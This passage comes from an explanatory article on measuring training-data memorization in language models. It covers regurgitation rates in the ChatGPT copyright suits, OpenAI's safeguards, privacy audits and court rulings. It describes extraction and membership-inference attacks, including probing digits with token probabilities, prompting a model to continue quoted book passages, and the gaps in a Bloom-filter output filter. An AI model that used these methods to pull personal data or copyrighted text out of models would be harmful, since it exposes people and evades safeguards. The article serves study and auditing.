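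OpenAI gives the rate for the 14 book instances as 0.00007% right after mentioning the 95 million outputs, but that is the rate per conversation. The rate per output is about a fifth of that. The table also divides the counts by the number of works in each case, which is 212 for the books and, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), more than 10.8 million for the articles.

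| Divided by | 24 news instances | 14 book instances |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million conversations | 0.00012% | 0.00007% |
| 95 million outputs | 0.000025% | 0.000015% |
| Works in the case | At most 0.00022% | At most 6.6% |

The second row assumes that the news search covered the same outputs. The last row gives upper limits because several instances could come from one work. The news rate per conversation is less than twice the book rate, but the limit per work is about 30,000 times as high for books as for news. This is because the publishers are suing over whole archives, while the authors are suing over a couple of hundred well-known books.

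The publishers' own rates also measure different quantities. Each publisher looked for its own articles, and The New York Times alone claims about six million, so a smaller publisher would expect fewer matches. The Intercept's rate must also have a different denominator, because even one instance in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, more than twice the rate its expert calculated.

Another possible denominator is the number of conversations related to the publishers' works. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a filing in the dispute over access to the logs that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000, and 24 instances in 2,000 conversations would be 1.2%.

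The 1.2% isn't a reliable estimate, because the publishers hadn't yet received the conversations when OpenAI wrote this, and a conversation might count as related because it contained the publishers' text. But the rate among people who ask ChatGPT about a particular article is probably far higher than 0.00012%, since almost all the conversations in the sample were about something else.

OpenAI argued against producing the whole sample by saying that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that claim, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Without those conversations, nobody could have calculated a rate for ordinary use.

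### How many instances a day

A rate this low can still produce instances every day. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, the news rate would give 1,200 instances a week, or about 170 a day. The book rate would add about 100 a day. With ten conversations per person, the two figures would be about 1,700 and 1,000 a day.

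These numbers are imprecise partly because they rest on a count of only 24. If the conversations were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.00008% to 0.00018%, or 110 to 255 news instances a day if each person has one conversation a week. The calculation also applies a rate from older models to today's number of users, though newer models and filters may have changed it.

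The daily count covers only these plaintiffs' works. ChatGPT's training data also contained books by other authors, articles from other publishers, and an enormous amount of text that nobody is suing over.

Studies that count any reproduced text find much more of it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots of the time everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and measured how much of the output was made up of snippets of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. For some kinds of task, the share was as high as 15%. People writing for the same tasks reproduced far less.

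Fifty characters are only about ten words, so many of these snippets are probably stock phrases. Barmina and colleagues' stricter test, described earlier, required a match of 50 tokens, and 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs from everyday prompts contained one. Even 0.4% is about 16,000 times the rate per output for the publishers' articles. The models were different, but most of the gap probably comes from counting matches to any training text instead of only to particular works.

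### What deliberate prompting recovered

The same two briefs contain results from experts who set out to make the models reproduce the plaintiffs' works.

| Who ran the test | Works | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 710 random articles | Over 68,000 outputs | No instances |
| OpenAI's expert | 19 random articles, one from each outlet | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts | 2.3% of the text, on average |
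| Experts for three publisher groups | Those groups' articles | Over 250 million prompts | Part of the text of under 2.6% of the articles |
| Authors' expert | The authors' books | Over 5.3 million prompts | Longest unbroken passage: 1,899 words |

The first test used prompts about the articles but no adversarial techniques. Finding nothing in 68,000 outputs implies a rate below about 0.004% for such prompts. That limit is more than 150 times the rate per output in the real conversations, so the test can't rule out that asking about an article makes its text more likely to appear.

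The second test covered only 19 articles, and the amount recovered could have varied widely among them. If the expert had recovered 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18, the average would still have been 2.3%.

The publishers' experts used models that aren't available to the public and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't change. They got less than 4.4% of the text, on average, from the articles they partly recovered. These numbers are small for any one article, as OpenAI presents them, but the three groups include The New York Times, and 2.6% of its six million articles alone would be more than 150,000. If the true share is close to OpenAI's upper limit, the experts got some text from thousands of times as many articles as turned up in the conversations.

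Even that share is an average over an unusually old collection. OpenAI notes that The New York Times published over 95% of its articles in the case before November 2015, and two thirds before 1981. Old articles probably have few copies on the web, so a publisher can't use the average for the whole archive to estimate how much of its most popular recent work a model has memorized.

The authors' expert relied almost entirely on prompts that quoted passages from the books and told the model to continue them word for word. His longest result, from *A Game of Thrones*, is more than 15 times as long as the longest book passage in OpenAI's search of real conversations. OpenAI stresses that it is only 0.62% of the book, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the book the model memorized, because other prompts could have recovered other passages. The result is clear evidence that the model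 memorized text from the book, although users almost never saw memorized text in practice.

### Four safeguards between the training text and the user

The conversations and the deliberate tests differ partly because of what users ask for. They may also differ because of OpenAI's efforts to prevent regurgitation, which the company divides into four kinds.

The first is deduplication. OpenAI had begun removing repeated text by 2019, for GPT-2. For GPT-3, it added fuzzy deduplication, which also finds near copies. For later models, it looked for repeated passages in otherwise different documents, such as a paragraph that many book reviews quote.

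OpenAI also avoids training on an excerpt again until the model has gone through the rest of the dataset. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. Both make it harder for a model to rely on details of a single example.

After this first phase, OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. It reports that this training was very successful in internal evaluations and that it kept improving the methods through 2023 and 2024.

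The last safeguard is a filter that checks text as the model generates it. Comparing every output with the whole training set would take too much computing, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, as Ippolito and colleagues did in their experiments. It works like this:

1. Start with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. Run each forbidden sequence through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn the text into positions in the row. Set the bits at those positions to 1.
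3. For each sequence in a new output, calculate its positions in the same way.
4. If any of those bits is still 0, the sequence isn't on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is, though other sequences may have set the same bits.

For example, the filter wrongly flags fewer than 1% of unlisted sequences if it uses ten bits per listed sequence and seven hash functions. A list of a billion sequences then takes up 1.25 gigabytes, however long each sequence is.

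The filter can catch only the sequences on its list, which OpenAI filled with those its own tests found prone to regurgitation. A passage that those tests missed would get through. Near copies may also get through, as they did in the experiments by Ippolito and colleagues.

ChatGPT's answers in these conversations depended on all four safeguards and on what users chose to ask, so the conversations are evidence about ChatGPT as a product rather than about how much its models have memorized.

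OpenAI cites the low counts as proof that the safeguards are highly effective. Proving that would require running the same prompts with and without the safeguards. The closest thing to that test in the case is 88 million older logs from before OpenAI introduced the filter. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the original 20 million, they would account for the 108 million conversations that the authors' side searched.

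If so, and if the authors' 31 instances include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the other 17 came from the 88 million unfiltered conversations. That is a rate of about 0.00002%, lower than the 0.00007% in the 20 million. If the filter had greatly reduced regurgitation, the rate should have been higher in the unfiltered conversations. But the comparison is weak evidence about the filter either way, because the two sides may have counted near copies differently and people may have used ChatGPT differently in its first months.

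### The dispute over the 20 million conversations

The publishers argue that the sample isn't representative and that OpenAI is to blame. They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted 20 million as a first step. In July 2026, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

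In their first objection, they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, some of them in violation of a court order. In May 2025, Judge Wang had ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Both sides agreed to end that continuing duty, with some exceptions, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York.

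The deleted conversations include those that users removed themselves and those from ChatGPT's temporary mode. Their absence would bias the rate only if they differed from the conversations that were kept. Nobody can now check whether they did, but they might have, because someone using ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall may be more likely to delete the conversation afterwards.

The second objection is that OpenAI replaced 10% of the conversations selected for the sample. The publishers attribute just over a million replacements to deletions and 731,402 to a processing error, together somewhat less than 10% of the sample. They also say the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. That matters for their claims about web browsing but less for measuring memorization, because text from a web search doesn't come from the model's parameters.

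Replacements on this scale couldn't have hidden a high rate unless the missing conversations were very unusual. Suppose OpenAI replaced two million conversations and all 24 instances were in the other 18 million. For the original selection to have contained twice as many instances, the missing two million would have needed to contain another 24, which is nine times the rate in the rest.

The third objection is about redaction. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, which an AI tool had made to protect users' privacy. Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, this version still hid names and web addresses they needed for their searches.

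Redaction can lower a count of verbatim matches. If the redaction tool blanks out "Wexcombe" in a copied sentence about the harbour clock, a search for the exact sentence finds nothing. A search for shorter fragments could still find the copied sentence, but would return more coincidental matches.

OpenAI rejects the accusations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in its reply that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case". According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the publishers had mischaracterized events and based their request on routine practices in a large case. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the older logs came from the same body of conversations as the sample.

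The objections are good reasons not to treat 0.00012% as a precise rate for all ChatGPT conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that regurgitation of these articles was common. The publishers' experts also found very few instances, and the authors' side found only 31 after adding tens of millions of conversations from outside the disputed sample.

The plaintiffs' briefs from September 2026 give no competing public rate. The authors, who file as the Class Plaintiffs (2026), state in a heading that the models reproduce their material to users, but nearly all the evidence below it is redacted. OpenAI maintains that the authors admit ChatGPT doesn't give users even excerpts of their books. PPC Land reports that the publishers pressed their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, the other defendant, because they want a decision on the sanctions first.

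OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 instances on October 23, 2026, in its opposition to the publishers' motion. The court had not ruled on that motion by the next day, when PayAuthors described the filing in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

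## What to measure for privacy

Dividing 24 copied passages by 20 million conversations is a reasonable way to measure how often ordinary ChatGPT users receive copied text. The rate is less useful for privacy, where the harm falls on particular people. If a chatbot gives a stalker a woman's home address, she is in danger even if it never reveals anyone else's.

Suppose a model's training data contained the phone numbers of a million people. For ten of them, the model gives the right number in one try out of ten when someone prompts it with the person's name. For everyone else, the chance is practically zero. The average chance per try is one in a million, but anyone who asks about one of the ten has about a 90% chance of getting the number within 22 tries. A useful privacy measure therefore estimates each person's exposure separately and reports the highest values, along with the number of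 people above some limit.

A random sample of 10,000 people would miss all ten of those people about 90% of the time. A tester therefore has to check everyone or start with people who are likely to be exposed, such as those whose details appear many times in the training data.

### Why the standard test misses a phone number

A notice in the training data might tell readers to call Ada Penrose on 01632 960417 about the harbour clock, followed by a paragraph about opening hours. The number takes up about ten tokens. If the model gives the whole number a probability of 0.9 but each of the next 40 tokens only 0.3, its probability of generating the full 50-token suffix is about 10⁻²¹. An exact-match test would almost certainly record a failure, although the model would give out Penrose's number nine times out of ten. The tester should score the number by itself.

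A test that uses greedy decoding can miss a number that the model has nearly memorized. Chen and Shokri give the invented example of a model trained on "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the first six digits, the model continues with "666", so the test records a failure. But if it is also given the 7, it produces the last two digits correctly. An attacker who tried all ten possibilities for the seventh digit would therefore get ten candidate numbers, one of them correct. Chen and Shokri assume that the attacker has a document that was partly leaked or had its personal details redacted, and can see the model's 20 most probable tokens at each step, as some commercial services allow.

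The wording hardly matters when a model reveals a medical fact. If a training document mentions that Penrose has type 1 diabetes, an output about her insulin injections reveals nearly as much as a copy, but a test for copies with a limited number of edits would miss it, whatever the limit. The tester has to ask about the fact and judge the answers, preferably using several differently worded questions. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-J to give a different surname for the US president. The edited model gave the new name in response to the test prompt but still gave the old one in response to a related prompt.

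Short answers also need controls more than long ones. A model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks if a person has diabetes will be right about every diabetic without having memorized anything about them. If all phone numbers in Wexcombe begin with 01632 960, a model that knows this will guess a resident's number correctly once in 1,000 tries on average. The tester therefore needs to ask the same questions about similar people who don't appear in the training data.

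### When the prompt gives the answer away

Prompts taken from real documents often contain part of the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates estimates. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public collection of web pages, and tested three models trained on it. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an address or number and checked whether its greedy output contained the missing detail.

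They also gave each prompt a cue score between 0 and 1, based on the longest run of characters it shared with the missing detail. The table shows their results for the largest model, mGPT3-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Measure | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the preceding text | 1.08% (527) | 0.23% (118) |
| Average cue score when recovered | 0.90 | 0.85 |
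| Average cue score when not recovered | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Recovered from questions about a named person | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |
| Real details produced from a general request | 140 | 2,074 |

When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the recovery rate fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers had followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. About 80% of the email addresses that the models recovered from a person's name were Gmail addresses, mostly in an obvious format such as first name, dot, last name.

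Most of the 1.08% is probably pattern completion. The most convincing evidence is that addresses and numbers absent from the training data also became more probable as the cue score rose, in almost the same way, and the models recovered some of them. Pattern completion could also affect the Enron results in Luo and colleagues' study of diffusion models, because the 100 tokens before an email address may well include its owner's name.

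However, dropping every prompt with a strong cue also discards real memorization. Many people's email addresses contain their names, so a memorized address will often have a high cue score. Comparing members with non-members who have equally strong cues would account for lucky guesses without excluding these people.

For the last row of the table, Luo and colleagues asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. They call the resulting leakage negligible because under 0.3% of mGPT3-13B's answers were real. But there were 2,074 real phone numbers, which could mean that many people with a complaint. Some of the matches are surely coincidences, since a random number in the right format will sometimes match one in so large a collection. Many of the email addresses were also general ones beginning with "info" or "service". Counting how often the outputs match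 real numbers from outside the training data would show how many matches to expect by chance.

An address that anyone could guess from a name is still personal information, but the model adds little to the danger. Privacy risk depends on how much the model improves an attacker's chances over guessing without it. These results also come from fairly small base models, and Luo and colleagues didn't test details added in later training.

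### Was this record in the training data?

Sometimes the fact that a person's record was in the training data is itself private. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its addiction clinic's files, anyone who can tell that a particular person's file was included learns that the person was a patient there. Trying to determine whether a record was in the training data is called membership inference. A successful attack usually reveals much less when the record is a page from the public web.

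A simple attack checks how well the model predicts the record, but some records are easy to predict for any model. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, corrects for this with the same kind of comparison that underlies counterfactual memorization:

1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them have seen the record.
2. Measure how well each reference model predicts the record, and fit one distribution to the models that saw it and another to those that didn't.
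3. Measure how well the target model predicts the record, and calculate how much more likely that result is under the first distribution than under the second.
4. Declare the record a member if this ratio is above a threshold set for a chosen false-positive rate.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran this attack on a far larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4 containing up to about 50 million passages. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.50.

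| Model and training | Score |
|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, one pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million parameters, one pass | 0.689 |
| 489 million parameters, one pass | 0.547 |
| 1 billion parameters, one pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million parameters, one pass over all the data | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters, two passes over half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters, ten passes | 0.797 |

The attack never reached 0.70 when the model was trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size. Repeated passes made the attack more successful, so fine-tuning may be riskier, because developers often train on a small, sensitive dataset several times.

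These averages don't show how much the result for a single passage depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so passages, changing only the order of the data. The overall score was stable at about 0.75. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half the copies leading to "member" and half to "non-member". Passages that came late in training tended to be easier to detect, so a person's exposure may depend partly on where her record fell in the training order.

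Success at membership inference didn't predict extraction. Of the 1,000 passages that the attack ranked most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. The probability of the model generating a passage's 50-token suffix was 0.0067 for the most extractable of the 1,000 and below 10⁻⁴³ for most of them. A privacy audit therefore has to test for both membership inference and extraction.

Attacks that take little compute can make a model look safer than it is. Luo and colleagues tried eight attacks, not including LiRA, on passages containing email addresses. Average scores were between 0.50 and 0.60, and they concluded that the practical risk was limited. But Hayes and colleagues point out that attacks often do no better than guessing when they don't use reference models trained for the purpose, so a score near 0.50 may be due to a weak attack rather than a private model.

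### An upper bound from differential privacy

Extraction and membership tests can show only that exposure is at least as high as they measured. Differential privacy sets a limit from the other side. A training procedure *A* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) is in *S*] + δ

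Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what someone learns from the trained model, such as a phone number in its output. Adding or removing the record can multiply the probability of any such result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect, and a larger ε gives weaker protection.

Google guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for *VaultGemma*. Since e² is about 7.4, any membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most about 7.4% of members. If a model trained without a certain nine-digit number would produce it once in a billion tries, a model trained with it would produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion. The limit applies to short strings, paraphrases and long copies, and to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

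Google got this guarantee by changing how it trained the model. At each training step, the software calculates the change that each sequence would make to the parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then combines the changes from about 518,000 sequences and adds random noise.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. Google included some documents in the training data up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate sequence. ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so seven copies of one page have an ε of 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. The guarantee would then allow the model to produce the nine-digit number about once in 1,000 tries. A number that appears on 50 different websites has no meaningful guarantee. These are worst cases, and the real exposure may be far lower.

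Google's memorization test detected no memorization in VaultGemma, which is consistent with the guarantee. But the test used 50-token suffixes, so it alone doesn't show that short personal details are safe.

Training with differential privacy makes a model considerably less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, answered 39.8% correctly, and GPT-2 XL answered 6.0%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same three models by FactScore, the percentage of factual statements in a model's output that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, the scores were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%. Differential privacy probably doesn't account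 for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe.

### Can a model be personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People have rights over such data, including the right to see it, correct it and have it erased. If a trained model counts as personal data, those rights extend to the model, and the law also covers anyone who stores or shares it.

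The data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark take the view that language models contain no personal data. According to Nolte and colleagues, they argue that training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, so the model is like a statistical report, which gives only general conclusions about a group.

Nolte and colleagues reply that the format is irrelevant. Nobody can read a JPEG file's raw data either, but the file is personal data if it holds a picture of an identifiable person. A model can contain a fact even if nobody can point to where it is stored. In their view, a model is personal data if someone can use reasonable means to extract personal data that was in its training set. They also suspect that the opposing view is based more on worries about impractical consequences than on the law.

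Their example, in which GPT-J names the US president, is weak evidence about private people, though they chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone else. The private contact details that researchers extracted from GPT-2 in 2020 are better evidence. They refute the claim that language models never contain personal data, but they don't show that all models do.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, recommends judging case by case whether a model is anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of queries producing it, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider "all the means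 reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and whatever else an attacker may know. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

Nolte and colleagues read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The EDPB wrote, more cautiously, that such models cannot be considered anonymous in all cases.

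A low average extraction rate can't satisfy a test that applies to every person. An output filter alone can't satisfy it either, because the EDPB wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model. The EDPB also warns that resisting known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It mentions personal data that a model infers statistically, whether accurate or not, so a correctly guessed email address could matter legally even if the model never memorized it. But the EDPB doesn't say how small a likelihood has to be to count as insignificant, or how many queries are reasonable, so developers who claim that a model is anonymous have to state and defend their own limits.

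### A privacy report card

Developers could publish five items instead of a single memorization rate. A person's exposure is the chance of obtaining at least one of the tested details about them within a stated number of tries.

| Item | What to report | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure per person | The highest values, and how many people are above a stated limit | A search of the training data for personal details, then at least one pass through the model for each detail |
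| Attacker's knowledge | Separate results for a general request, a name, and a document with the details blanked out | Another round of testing for each level of knowledge |
| Query budget | Exposure after one try, 1,000 tries and 100,000 tries | Very little with token probabilities; a great many outputs without them |
| Controls | The same results for similar people who weren't in the training data | About twice as much testing, or far more if the tester trains reference models |
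| Upper bound | ε, δ and the unit they protect, or a statement that no bound exists | More computing and a less capable model |

The search is probably the hardest part. Luo and colleagues kept only passages with a single name to avoid linking an address to the wrong person, but a full audit would also have to cover people who are named alongside others. The finished list would itself be sensitive and need protection. For a commercial model, only the developer can compile it. A private person can still test the model for her own details, and if it outputs them, she learns that her own information is exposed, which an average can't show.

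A tester who can't see token probabilities needs about 30 million outputs, for each level of attacker knowledge, to search reliably for 10,000 details that each appear once in 1,000 tries. Developers can read the probabilities directly, so they have little reason to report only one greedy output per prompt.

A developer can easily create good controls by leaving a random selection of pages with personal details, along with any copies, out of the training data. Once training is over, the tester has to look for newer pages or train reference models instead. Hayes and colleagues needed 128 reference models for a typical attack.

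The developer also has to decide on an upper bound before training, because applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning doesn't remove what the base model has already memorized. The bound takes the most resources of these measures, but it is the only one that covers people whose details nobody thought to test.

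## What to measure for copyright

A copyright claim concerns a particular work, so an average over the whole training set is little help. The right measurement also depends on the legal question, and a lawsuit can raise three: whether the model itself contains a copy, whether a particular output infringes, and whether training on the work was lawful. In the United States, the last question usually depends on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, based largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

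| Legal question | What to count | Match rule | Prompts and effort | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain a copy? | Share of one work, and the longest passages | Verbatim or nearly so, compared with similar unseen text | Strong methods, with the effort stated | The model's parameters |
| Does an output infringe? | Protected expression in that output | Strict for factual works, looser for fiction | What the user actually typed | The product that gave the answer |
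| Was training fair use? | How much of the work users can get instead of buying it | Readable text, even with small errors | Effort and cost that a real user might accept | The product, and any downloadable version |

### Does the model contain a copy?

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, explains why the first question matters. If a model contains a copy of a novel, making or copying the model infringes copyright unless a defence applies, even if nobody ever prompts for the novel. Developers who let people download their models would therefore face more liability than those who keep them on their own servers. A court could also order a model's destruction, and removing a single book from a trained model is very difficult.

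Lemley and Cooper explain that under US law, a copy is any physical object that stores a work for more than a moment, whatever the technology. People must be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from that object, with a machine if necessary.

According to *The Files are in the Computer*, a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in this sense. The parameters stay on a disk for as long as someone keeps them, and a computer can turn them back into the text. Nobody can point to the parameters that hold a given chapter, but the law doesn't require that. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare a model to a JPEG image that is blurry in most places and sharp in a few, where the sharp parts are the memorized works. They count a work as memorized only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model, with a probability high enough to rule out coincidence.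 The matched comparison described earlier is a good test of that last condition.

Lemley and Cooper accept the science but expect courts to require more. They predict that a model will count as containing a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward, and they divide works into three classes:

- Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening words, with the same result every time. A court would probably find a copy in that model.
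- The same procedure recovered nothing close to the text of *Sandman Slim*, so there is no copy of that novel in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods can tell.
- Some works come out only after hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model then holds a set of ingredients rather than a copy.

For the third class, they argue that if a prompt yields the work once in 1,000 tries, nobody would claim that the model already contained the other 999 outputs. Microsoft Word can also produce all seven *Harry Potter* books, but only if someone types them in.

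They also give a reason to doubt this argument. The memorized text might have a probability of one in 1,000, and each of the other 999 outputs one in 100 million. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, could then return the memorized text every time. A work could therefore move from the third class to the first because a tester chose a better search method, even though the model had not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the state of extraction research, but this variation makes it hard for a developer to know, when releasing a model, whether it is legal.

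One of their supporting figures also looks wrong. They put extraction probabilities for *Harry Potter* and *1984* at over 95% in all locations, but in the book study, suffixes with a probability of at least 50% covered only 43% of *Harry Potter*. The generation of the whole book from its opening words is better evidence for their first class.

Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law based only on what reaches people, but doubt that current US law allows this. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, including Meta in the case discussed below, and says he had no clients as of July 2026.

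### The case for separating memorization from copyright

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that extracting a work from a model doesn't prove that the model contains a copy of it. The paper compares models with PDF files. A standard PDF reader opens any file without knowing what is in it, whereas a researcher extracting a book chooses prompts for that purpose and often supplies part of the text. An encrypted PDF holds all the information in the original, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy. The paper also compares extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with specialist tools.

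Haviv and colleagues also consider who does the copying, and compare the person who writes an extraction prompt to the subscribers in a US case about a remote video recorder. The court held that the subscribers made the recordings, because they pressed the button and the company's system responded automatically.

Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether training put it in the model. They particularly object to a comparison with brain scans, from which researchers can reconstruct images that a person has seen. A separate system turns the scan into a picture and fills in what is missing, whereas in extraction the model being tested produces the text itself.

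The objection about prior knowledge is partly valid for a test that supplies 50 tokens of the real book before every suffix, since only someone who has the book can run it. The objection is weak against the *Harry Potter* result, where the prompt was "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the program later added only chapter headings. An expert who wants to prove that a model contains a copy should therefore measure coverage and also try to generate long passages from a short opening.

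Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the extraction studies described earlier, wrote an essay in 2025 on what his privacy papers do and don't show about copyright. According to Haviv and colleagues, he makes three points: the research was about personal information, it didn't measure how models behave on average, and its results are lower bounds. The first two are reasons not to treat an extraction rate as the rate at which users receive infringing text. The third helps copyright owners, because a low rate doesn't prove that a model has memorized little. Lemley and Cooper quote Carlini as acknowledging that models "sometimes" directly output text or images from their training data.

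TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* (2025) cites the essay to support a stronger conclusion, that memorization should stay out of legal arguments because it is rare and "the proof is in the output". But the rarity of memorization across a training set does not answer the complaint of an owner whose work was memorized. The post also accepts that a copyright owner has a case if she can prove that a model can reproduce her work, which she would do by testing the model on that work.

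### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about models within a week of each other. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songwriters. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reported that both sides agreed OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, so the hearing focused on memorization and reproduction. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court found that both storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in its output infringed copyright.

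According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the evidence was that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple questions. Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". Small differences in these probabilities matter over a whole lyric. If each token in a 300-token lyric had a probability of 99%, random sampling would produce the whole lyric about once in 20 tries, but at 95% it would take about five million.

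OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. The court rejected this defense because a memorized lyric stays in the finished model and isn't used for further analysis. The model reproduced the lyrics so easily that Lemley and Cooper's stricter test would probably have given the same result. The case therefore doesn't settle how a German court should treat a work that a model reproduces once in 1,000 tries. The ruling covers only the nine lyrics, according to the European legal database IRIS Merlin, and Lemley and Cooper report that it is under appeal.

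The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty dropped its claims about outputs, and also dropped its claims about training after accepting that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge held that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by IRIS Merlin.

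The court in Getty's case over Stable Diffusion never had to decide between competing measurements of memorization, so its ruling is not a finding that the model had memorized nothing. Getty didn't argue that the model stored its photographs, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judgment is therefore weak evidence about how an English court would treat a model shown to reproduce a novel.

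Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that Getty had received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, the result may cover only the version of Stable Diffusion that people in the UK can download. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the online version runs on servers abroad, so Stability may not have imported it.

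### Does an output infringe?

For copyright, the best rule for counting a match depends on the work. Haviv and colleagues distinguish thin protection from thick. A news report that mostly conveys facts has thin protection, so copying has to be almost exact to infringe. Anyone may repeat the facts themselves, such as that the Wexcombe clock is eleven minutes slow. A novel has thick protection, which can extend to its characters and the structure of its story even when the wording is different.

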